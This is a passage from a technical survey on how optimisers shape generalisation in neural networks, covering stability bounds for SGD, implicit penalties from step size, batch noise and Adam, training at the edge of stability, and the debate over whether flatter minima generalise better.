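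This link between speed and generalisation is narrower than the title suggests. Doubling the step size and halving the number of steps leaves the limit unchanged, and a slow run can have a small gap even though its limit is high. The proof covers only plain gradient steps, so it does not apply to optimisers such as Adam, which gain speed by rescaling them. Hardt and colleagues warned that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) examines this question.

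The bound requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't contradict the result on two passes. Suppose the loss is |w|, which has a kink at zero, and two runs are at 0.001 and −0.001. A step of size 0.1 takes them to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198 even though both used the same example. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* that SGD and gradient descent can be inherently less stable on such losses. In the worst case, the distance between two SGD runs after T steps of size η is of order η√T, which is already a constant after one pass with steps of size 1/√n.

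With a smooth loss, the gap after two passes is at most of order 1/√n, so the sudden overfitting cannot occur. Hardt and colleagues also note that gradient descent can then match SGD's rate of 1/√n, using on the order of n^(3/2) gradient computations instead of n. The difference in how well the two methods predict therefore depends on the loss not being smooth.

### How far the proofs apply to networks

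Each negative result proves that a bad problem exists, not that such problems are common. Burla and Livni say their own theorem does not mean that close fits fail on every convex problem. The constructions depend on losses designed to store past examples in the weights and then use that record to make predictions on new data worse. Nothing in the proofs suggests that images or text would produce such losses. The guaranteed harm can also be very small. For 34 or more passes, the lower bound on excess loss proved by Vansover-Hager and colleagues is at most about 0.00004.

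More passes can also help. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that in linear regression, SGD with many passes and a suitable step-size schedule reaches the best possible rate. One pass can do far worse when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Deep networks often reach almost zero training loss under SGD, the opposite of benign underfitting, and the guarantee for one pass does not cover them because their losses are not convex.

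Hardt and colleagues extended their stability bound to non-convex losses, but only for smooth losses and step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t. They also trained pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one example. The weights moved apart much more slowly than the theory allows, so the bound is pessimistic. Halving the step size typically halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10, where they used no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. But they compared step sizes after equal numbers of epochs, so the runs with smaller steps may also have fitted the training data less closely.

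## How step size and noise act as a hidden penalty

The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues favours small steps, but in practice large steps often give higher test accuracy, even when small steps are given enough computing time to fit the training data better. One explanation is that an optimiser with finite steps and noisy gradients moves as if the training loss had an extra term, which theorists have calculated in several cases.

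### The effect of finite steps

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The weights w move continuously with velocity −∇L(w), where L is the training loss. A gradient descent step of size η only approximates this flow over a time η, because it ignores how the gradient changes along the way. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) calculates the difference with backward error analysis. This technique from numerical mathematics finds a modified flow that stays closer to the points gradient descent visits. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L.

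1. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights to w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, ignoring terms of order η³.
2. Gradient descent moves them to w − η∇L, so the two differ by (η²/2)H∇L.
3. Adding −(η/2)H∇L to the velocity of the flow cancels this difference.
4. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the added velocity equals −(η/4)∇‖∇L‖².

The modified flow is therefore gradient flow on a different loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

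Gradient descent behaves as if it penalised large gradients, and the penalty grows with the step size η. Adding this penalty to the loss makes gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, a closer approximation to it, reducing the error over one step from order η² to order η³.

For L = w²/2 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905. Adding the penalty, 0.025w², gives a modified loss of 0.525w², and gradient flow on that loss multiplies w by e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.900. The penalty exists only relative to gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that comparing a full-batch step with −η∇L would leave no difference to explain.

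This penalty, like the gradient penalty that approximates SAM, is zero at every minimum, so it affects the outcome only by changing the optimiser's path. Suppose a model multiplies its input by ab and should output 1 for an input of 1, so that L = (1 − ab)²/2. The loss is zero whenever ab = 1, and its curvature at these minima is a² + b². Gradient flow from a = 2 and b = 0 ends near (2.06, 0.49), where the curvature is about 4.5. Gradient descent from the same point with step size 0.4 ends near (1.83, 0.55), where the curvature is about 3.7. The second solution is flatter, but both make identical predictions because the output depends only on the product ab. In a larger network, a different path can also lead to a different function.

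Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks of various widths on handwritten digits. Among the networks that fitted every training image, those trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher peak test accuracy. Changing the step size can affect training in other ways, so they also added a multiple of ‖∇L‖² to the loss explicitly. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 per cent, which shows that such a penalty can help. But they could choose its strength freely, while the strength of the implicit penalty is always η/4. The gain therefore does not show that the implicit penalty explains the benefit of large steps.

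### Why batch size matters

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD that uses each example once per epoch. Two batches are enough to see how it works. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the starting weights, and H₁ and H₂ their matrices of second derivatives. After a step on the first batch and then one on the second, the weights are

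w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

The last term appears because SGD computes the second gradient after the weights have moved. The opposite order gives H₁g₂ instead, so the average over both orders is (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂). Gradient flow on the whole training set would give (η²/2)(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂), which also contains H₁g₁ and H₂g₂. SGD lacks these two terms, and their absence has the same effect as a penalty on ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖². With m batches, SGD on average follows gradient flow on

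L + (η/4m)(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₘ‖²)

The average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients around it. Averaging over b examples divides the variance of a single example's gradient by about b. If Γ is that single-example variance, the modified loss for batches much smaller than the training set is approximately

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4b)Γ

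For small batches the last term dominates, and it depends only on the ratio of step size to batch size. A step size of 0.1 with batches of 32 gives the same penalty as 0.2 with batches of 64.

The new term penalises differences between the examples' gradients. If half the examples have a gradient of 3 and half have −3, the full gradient is zero and gradient descent stops. But Γ is 9, so SGD still tends to move towards points where the gradients differ less, even if the training loss there is slightly higher. When the model can interpolate, every example's gradient is zero at an exact fit, so the penalty again affects only the path SGD takes to reach one.

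Smith and colleagues tested this by training a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at constant step sizes. Test accuracy was highest at a step size of 2⁻⁶, but training accuracy was highest at 2⁻¹⁰, a step size 16 times smaller. However, this comparison uses accuracy rather than loss.

They then added the penalty to the loss, with an adjustable strength in place of η. At a small step size of 2⁻⁹, the best strength was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best step size without the penalty. With that strength, a single step size gave both the highest training accuracy and the highest test accuracy. For this network, an explicit penalty could provide most of the benefit of a large step, which is evidence against the claim that nothing can replace the optimiser. The penalty typically adds five to ten times the computation. These runs still used small batches, so a stricter test would add the penalty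 to full-batch training.

Another experiment separated the effect of finite steps from that of noise. Smith and colleagues took n small steps on each batch before moving to the next. If the total movement per batch is held fixed, the noise stays roughly the same, but the penalty is n times weaker. After 400 epochs, with the step size tuned for each n, test accuracy was 93.5 per cent for n = 1 and 88.8 per cent for n = 16.

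The derivation assumes that the weights move little over a whole epoch, a condition that Smith and colleagues call extreme. With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a step size of 2⁻⁶, the step sizes in one epoch add up to about 24. The approximation would then be safe only if the curvature were well below 1/24, and measured curvatures are often far larger. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) also assumes that the weights move little, but it doesn't limit the curvature. Under these assumptions, the penalty acts mainly along the flat directions of the loss and almost disappears along the steep ones.

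### Drift among solutions with zero loss

Ordinary SGD stops moving once every example's gradient is zero. If the labels contain new random errors at each step, SGD keeps moving, and its movement is biased in a particular direction.

The loss L = s(x)y²/2, with weights x and y, describes a valley. Its floor is the line y = 0, where the loss is zero for every x, and s(x) is the steepness of the walls at x. The slope along the valley, s′(x)y²/2, is zero on the floor, but on either side it pushes x towards places where the walls are less steep. Anything that keeps y bouncing between the walls therefore makes x drift towards flatter solutions.

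Suppose SGD adds a random error of +σ or −σ to each label at every step. The errors push y away from the floor, the gradient pushes it back, and y² settles at an average of about ησ²/2b. Each step then moves x by about −(η²σ²/4b)s′(x), as if the loss contained a penalty of (ησ²/4b)s(x). y² settles within about 1/η steps, but x needs about 1/η² steps to move appreciably. For a step size of 0.01, these are about 100 and 10,000 steps.

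*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proved a version of this for general smooth models. If SGD with label noise starts near an exact fit and its steps are small enough to be stable, it comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a sharpness penalty. The penalty is ησ²/b times a measure of sharpness. For small steps, that measure is a quarter of the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Larger steps give more weight to the largest curvature.

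Damian and colleagues started a ResNet-18 from two solutions that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76 per cent. The other came from a network that had first memorised random labels, and its test accuracy was 48 per cent. They continued training from each solution with SGD, changing each label with probability 0.2 at every step. The run from the first solution reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD with a random start, and the run from the second came within one percentage point of that accuracy. Test accuracy rose as the summed curvature fell.

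The starting points show that test accuracy can vary widely among networks that fit the training data perfectly. The improvement is weaker evidence that generalisation can improve at the same training loss. Noisy labels discourage a network from becoming fully confident, so its cross-entropy loss on the correct labels was probably higher at the end than at the start. One could also regard label noise as a change to the objective rather than part of the optimiser.

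Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved that this drift can reduce the number of examples a model needs. They studied a linear model whose d coefficients are built from products or squares of the weights, and only κ of those coefficients should be non-zero. SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ ln d examples to learn this model, while gradient descent from large starting weights needs on the order of d. With 10 non-zero coefficients out of 10,000, that is about 92 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants. The proof holds in the limit of very small steps and very long training.

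Not every kind of noise acts like a fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues constructed a problem on which ordinary minibatch noise makes SGD cycle forever, which could not happen if SGD kept lowering a single penalised loss.

### Training at the edge of stability

Large steps also limit curvature even without noise. On a loss with constant curvature a, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, and the weights swing from side to side as they converge. A step size of 0.11 gives −1.2, and the swings grow, as they do whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η.

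Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature of the training loss while training networks with full-batch gradient descent. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed at or just above that value, a regime they called the edge of stability. In this regime, the training loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the curvature rose again to the new limit of 300. With extremely small steps, the largest curvature of one network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

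The step size therefore determines which solutions a run can settle in. At a step size of 0.01, the curvature limit is 200, so gradient descent will not settle at a solution with a curvature of 500, even if its training loss is zero. At a step size of 0.001, the limit is 2,000, so it can settle there. Standard momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 raises the limit from 2/η to 3.8/η, where η is the step size. With cross-entropy loss, the curvature usually drops late in training as the network becomes confident, so the limit may no longer matter by the end.

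The valley explains why training does not diverge. When the curvature exceeds 2/η, the weights bounce between the walls in growing swings, which push them towards a flatter part of the valley until the swings shrink. This is the same mechanism as with label noise, except that instability causes the bouncing. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages out the swings to obtain a smooth path, which accurately predicted long stretches of full-batch training for several kinds of network. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that its final curvature is close to 2/η.

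Backward error analysis fails in this regime. With a curvature of 20 and a step size of 0.11, gradient descent diverges, but Barrett and Dherin's modified flow predicts rapid convergence, with the distance from the minimum shrinking to about 1% of its previous value at each step. In the central-flows experiments, the modified flow was slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow while training was stable. It failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arose.

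Under SGD, larger steps and smaller batches keep the largest curvature lower, and it does not settle at 2/η. Beneventano attributes this to the penalty from small batches, which moves the weights further than the gradient of the loss does once the curvature passes a certain threshold. This threshold is lower when the ratio of step size to batch size is larger.

### Adam can reward large gradients

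Adam has two momentum settings. β₁ controls how slowly old gradients fade from its average gradient M̂, and β₂ does the same for its average squared gradient V̂. The gradients in M̂ are on average β₁/(1 − β₁) steps old, which is 9 steps at the usual β₁ of 0.9. Those in V̂ are on average 999 steps old at the usual β₂ of 0.999.

When a weight's gradient is shrinking, both averages are too large, but V̂ is further out of date. Adam divides by √V̂, so its step is too small. When the gradient is growing, the step is too large. Adam therefore moves too little towards small gradients and too far towards large ones. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, made this precise with backward error analysis. Apart from its usual rescaling of each weight's step, full-batch Adam with a small ε approximately follows

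L + η[β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)]‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

| β₁ | β₂ | Multiple of η‖∇L‖₁ added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 (the usual default) | −990 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 (common for large language models) | −10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | +10 |

When the penalty is negative, Adam favours larger gradients, which gradient descent penalises. When ε is large compared with the gradients, Adam is practically gradient descent with momentum, so the extra term becomes a positive penalty on ‖∇L‖².

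Cattaneo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam until it classified the training images almost perfectly. Raising β₂ increased the gradient norm and lowered the best test accuracy, while raising β₁ had the opposite effect. Convolutional networks and vision transformers gave similar results. The researchers suggest that the reward for large gradients may partly explain why adaptive methods have sometimes generalised worse than SGD, but they note that Adam often does better on transformers.

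Batch noise can reverse the effect of these settings. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, found that noise adds terms to the coefficient of ‖∇L‖₁, in proportion to the noise scale divided by the batch size. The noise scale is the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. It is roughly the batch size at which the noise is as strong as the full gradient.

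With β₁ at 0.9, the effect of raising β₂ reverses at a batch size of about twice the noise scale. Raising β₂ strengthens the reward for large gradients when batches are larger than this, and weakens the reward or turns it into a penalty when they are smaller. If the noise scale is 1,000 examples, the default β₂ of 0.999 is better for batches of 100, and a β₂ equal to β₁ is better for batches of 10,000.

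Cattaneo and Shigida first tested this on a small transformer trained until it overfitted WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. With small batches, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation perplexity, but this effect gradually reversed as the batches grew. They then trained a language model of 280 million parameters on about 25 billion tokens. The effect of β₂ on validation loss, sharpness and gradient norm again reversed between small and large batches. Because they used each batch only once in this second test, the differences in validation loss need not reflect better generalisation at equal training loss.

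The theory of Adam is less exact than that of gradient descent. The full-batch result assumes bounded derivatives, which may not hold near the edge of stability, and its error bound becomes useless as ε approaches zero. The analysis of noise drops several terms and replaces each weight's ratio of noise to signal with one overall average, so Cattaneo and Shigida claim to predict only the direction of the effect. The main experiments in both papers vary β₁ and β₂ without adding the predicted term to the loss, so they test the theory less directly than Smith and colleagues did for SGD. The claim that a smaller gradient norm leads to better prediction also relies on a disputed link between flatness and generalisation.

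## Whether flatter solutions generalise better

Several of the explanations so far depend on flatness. SAM and SWA are designed to find flat regions of the training loss, and large steps and noisy gradients push SGD towards them. If flat solutions also predict new data better, an optimiser could improve generalisation by finding them, without lowering training loss. But researchers use several definitions of flatness, which can conflict, and much of the evidence that flatness helps is correlational.

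### Measures of sharpness

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The main measures of sharpness either summarise these curvatures or give the rise in loss when the weights change by a small amount δ.

| Measure | Definition | Value near a minimum |
|---|---|---|
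| Largest eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | – |
| Trace | Sum of the curvatures in all directions | – |
| Worst-case rise | Largest rise for any δ of length up to ρ | ρ²/2 × largest eigenvalue |
| Average-case rise | Average rise for a random δ with standard deviation ρ in each weight | ρ²/2 × trace |
| Adaptive versions | The same rises, but each weight moves in proportion to its own size | The same, after multiplying each entry of H by the sizes of its two weights |

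*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives the values in the last column, which hold when ρ is small. Away from a minimum, the worst-case rise in loss depends mostly on the size of the gradient.

The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian can rank the flatness of two solutions differently. Suppose one solution has curvatures of 10, 0 and 0 in three directions, and another has 4, 4 and 4. The second is flatter by the largest eigenvalue (4 against 10) but sharper by the trace (12 against 10).

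### Why flatness might help

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat solutions are simple because they take fewer bits to describe. Suppose the loss near a solution is aw²/2 and we can tolerate a rise of t. We can then round w by up to √(2t/a). If a falls from 100 to 1, we can round ten times as coarsely, which saves about 3.3 bits for that weight. According to minimum description length theory, models that take fewer bits to describe generalise better. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required the minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

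The other common argument, which came up in connection with SWA, is that if the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, the shift does less harm where the loss is flat. This assumes that flat and sharp curves shift equally far. Suppose instead that new data add the same slope, g, to a flat and a sharp curve of the form aw²/2. The minimum then moves by g/a, and the loss at the old minimum is g²/(2a) higher than at the new one. This difference is smaller for the sharper curve. So the argument depends on how the training data differ from new data, which the shape of the training loss alone does not determine.

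### The dispute over large batches

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* did much to make flatness a leading explanation for good generalisation. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They trained each one from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss they could reach by changing each weight w by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1), and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

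| Data and network | Training accuracy (%), small / large batch | Test accuracy (%), small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 99.66 / 99.92 | 98.03 / 97.81 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Speech sounds, fully connected | 99.99 / 98.35 | 64.02 / 59.45 | 1.4 / 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 99.89 / 99.66 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 29 / 707 |
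| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 99.99 / 99.99 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 8.7 / 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 99.56 / 99.88 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 30 / 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 99.10 / 99.57 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 13 / 422 |

Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins. In one experiment, they trained with small batches for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training from each copy with large batches. Training from the first few copies led to sharp solutions and no gain in test accuracy, while training from later copies led to flatter solutions with higher test accuracy.

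Their appendix weakens the case that sharpness caused the difference in test accuracy. When they trained the four image networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, large batches did better than small ones on two networks and came within about 1.5 percentage points on the others. The sharpness of the large-batch solutions was still between 103 and 469. Some of the original difference in sharpness may also reflect differences in the networks' confidence in their predictions.

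Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, offered a different explanation: large-batch runs generalise worse because they make fewer updates. With batches of 4,096 instead of 128, an epoch has 32 times fewer updates. They made three changes to large-batch training with momentum SGD, adding each to the one before:

1. They multiplied the step size by the square root of the increase in batch size, here about 5.7. The variance of an update is proportional to η²/b, for step size η and batch size b, so this keeps the noise in each update the same.
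2. They computed the statistics for batch normalisation on groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch.
3. They trained for enough extra epochs to make as many updates as the small-batch run.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | With larger steps | With small groups | With equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
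| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

On five of the six networks that Hoffer and colleagues list, the fully adjusted large-batch run had higher validation accuracy than the small-batch run. On the other, the Wide ResNet, it was 0.13 percentage points lower. They also found that continuing to train at a high step size after validation error had stopped falling improved final accuracy, though the improvement appeared only after they lowered the step size.

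Matching the number of updates took up to 32 times as many epochs, so the full remedy saved no computation. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes a remedy that needs less computation. On ImageNet, batches of up to 8,192 images caused no loss of accuracy when the step size grew in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up. This keeps the ratio of step size to batch size constant, so the hidden penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for small batches also stays constant.

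Large batches are therefore not inherently worse, but other optimiser settings still matter. Changing the step size and the number of updates moved validation accuracy by several percentage points. The results are also consistent with the flatness explanation. Hoffer and colleagues assumed in their informal argument that wide minima generalise better, and suggested that the weights need many updates to move far enough to reach them.

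### Rescaling changes sharpness but not predictions

A more basic objection is to the measures of flatness themselves. In a two-weight ReLU network that computes w₂ × max(0, w₁x) for an input x, replacing (w₁, w₂) with (αw₁, w₂/α), for any positive α, leaves the predictions unchanged. This is the same symmetry that motivated Path-SGD.

Its curvatures do change. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and label 1. For positive weights, the loss is then (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. At an exact fit, the curvature is w₂² with respect to w₁ and w₁² with respect to w₂.

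| α | w₁ | w₂ | Curvature for w₁ | Curvature for w₂ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 10,000 |

The curvature is multiplied by 1/α² for w₁ and by α² for w₂. In this example the largest eigenvalue equals the trace, so both can grow without limit while the training loss stays at zero and generalisation stays the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved this for ReLU networks in general and showed that the worst-case rise in loss has the same weakness. For example, in the last row, moving w₁ by 0.01 can set it to zero, which makes the network output zero for every input.

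Hochreiter and Schmidhuber originally defined flatness as the size of the connected region around a minimum where the error stays nearly constant. This definition fails in a different way. Dinh and colleagues found that the equivalent settings of the weights extend without limit, so the region around every such minimum is infinitely large and all these minima are equally flat by this definition.

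The objection shows that a sharp solution can generalise as well as a flat one, but not that training produces such lopsided weights. Sharpness could therefore still be informative about the networks that optimisers reach.

Adaptive sharpness removes the problem. In the example, multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight gives 1 + 1 = 2 in every row. But adaptive sharpness can still fall when a network becomes more confident without changing any predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing a network's outputs for each example by their standard deviation.

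### Correlations across many networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They varied seven settings, including the optimiser, step size and batch size, and stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached a fixed threshold. The networks therefore had about the same training loss, which is rare in studies of sharpness.

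They compared 40 measures by each one's rank correlation with the generalisation gap, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of networks that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If τ is 0.3, the two rankings agree on 65 per cent of pairs.

A measure can score well on τ for a trivial reason. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked only a network's depth, and otherwise guessed, would score 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results over all settings. The depth-only measure scored 0.11 on this stricter test. Measures related to sharpness did best overall, while many based on the size of the weights did poorly or correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction.

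An average can hide failures, however. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures from the same study. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation. On SVHN alone, some measures were quite reliable in 90 per cent of conditions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent networks, and the correlation mostly disappeared:

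- **Trained on ImageNet.** Across 56 vision transformers with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Without the adjustment for confidence, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.
- **Fine-tuned on ImageNet.** Sharpness did not predict which of 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, had the lowest ordinary test error. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter versions did consistently worse.
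- **Fine-tuned on text.** Fifty versions of the language model BERT differed only in their random seeds. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from about 45 to 95 per cent.

Not all of these networks had fitted their training data almost perfectly, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks predicted better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether sharpness included the adjustment for confidence. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

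They used a simple model to show why no single measure of sharpness predicts generalisation on every problem. The model is linear, but each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness of an exact fit is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and the worst-case sharpness is the size of the largest one. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sharpness of 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, with 1 against 0.5. Average-case sharpness is the better guide when the true rule uses few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is better when it uses many inputs about equally. They trained 200 such models to a loss of 10⁻⁵ on a problem with few relevant inputs, and average-case sharpness had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

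In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) propose measuring the soft rank of the Hessian H, which is roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature. This is related to the Takeuchi information criterion, a classical formula that estimates the generalisation gap as the trace of H⁻¹C divided by n, where C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples and n is the number of examples. In a calibrated model, whose confidence matches how often it is right, C is close to H, so each curved direction adds about 1/n to the estimated gap, however steep it is. Shoham and Mor-Yosef report reliable estimates as long as the network is not overconfident, but many networks trained to near-zero loss may not meet this condition. *Position* (2025), however, argues that many measures for predicting generalisation are fragile.

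### Flat solutions that memorise

Although some sharp solutions generalise well, the flattest solutions might still always do so. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using a simple task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace and trained two-layer networks using SAM with a batch size of one, which favours a small trace.

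| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Did SAM find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, if the training set meets a special condition | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a unit's input, and layer normalisation rescales the hidden signals of each example separately. Adding bias terms was enough to remove the link between flatness and generalisation. In the last row, SAM found a solution that generalises although equally flat ones do not, so Wen and colleagues concluded that SAM must do something besides reduce sharpness.

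*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) shows by construction how bias terms allow a flat network to memorise. One hidden unit stores each training example. Its incoming weights equal the example's inputs, and its bias is −(d − 1). The unit's total input is d − (d − 1) = 1 for the stored example and at most −1 for any other, so the ReLU outputs zero for every input except the stored example. The outgoing weight equals the example's label, which makes the training loss zero, but the network outputs zero for every new input.

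A second network generalises perfectly with just four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. In both networks, exactly one unit responds to each training example, so the traces are equal. With 30 inputs and 100 training examples, both traces are 32. The memorising network is flatter when measured by the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.32, compared with about 1.3 or more in the second network for a typical training set. But the memorising network has much larger weights. Its squared weights and biases add up to 87,200, compared with 16 in the second network.

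*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) adds that some networks that fit the training data but predict badly can be rescaled to be as flat as networks that predict well.

### Correlation and cause

Even a reliable correlation would not show that flatness improves generalisation. Jiang and colleagues point out that a training setting could lower sharpness and separately narrow the generalisation gap. Step size is a plausible example. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, larger steps generally went with lower sharpness, even when lower sharpness did not go with better prediction. Step size could also explain the reversed correlation for CLIP, because large steps during fine-tuning can damage pretrained features that work well on unusual images.

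The rescaling argument shows that sharpness can change while the network's function, and so its generalisation, stays the same. Seeking flatness can therefore help only if it leads the optimiser to a different function. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function, without a general preference for flat minima.

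Researchers can test whether flatness helps by making solutions flatter and checking whether they predict better. SAM has succeeded on images, but flatness may not be the reason, because SAM may change more than sharpness. Inan and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAM sometimes reached solutions that were not flat, and these sometimes generalised better.

Harwani ran a more direct test on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts held-out data well only much later. Harwani trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113 on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and counted a run as successful if accuracy passed 99 per cent on both the training and the held-out pairs. None of the 180 runs with SAM and no weight decay succeeded, although they reached the flattest solutions. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, some of which also used SAM, 99 per cent succeeded,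 and their solutions were much sharper, as measured by the top eigenvalue.

This is good evidence that SAM's pressure towards flatness is not enough to produce generalisation on these tasks. It is weaker evidence against an earlier claim by Han and colleagues that flatness is necessary, because whether the networks that generalised were flatter depends on the measure. For a one-layer transformer adding modulo 113, the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.055 with weight decay and 0.002 without any regularisation, so the networks that generalised were sharper. Han and colleagues' measure, which also accounts for the size of the last layer's weights, averaged 9.2 with weight decay and 48 without regularisation, so by that measure the networks that generalised were flatter, though individual runs varied widely. Networks trained without weight decay can also become very confident, which lowers the largest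 eigenvalue without improving their predictions.

Flatness may still affect how quickly a network generalises. Adding SAM to weight decay cut the number of epochs before the network generalised by a factor of up to four. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so computation fell by a factor of up to about two. Harwani suggests that SAM makes memorising solutions unstable at curvatures where gradient descent would remain. Gradient descent with step size η can settle where the curvature λ is below 2/η. In a simplified model of SAM, λ(1 + γλ) must be below that limit, where γ grows with the size of SAM's perturbation. If η and γ are both 0.1, the highest stable curvature is 20 for gradient descent and 10 for SAM. SAM would therefore leave a memorising solution with a curvature of 15, where gradient descent would stay. Weight decay would then favour the solution that generalises, because its weights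 are smaller.

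## Experiments that take the optimiser's influence away

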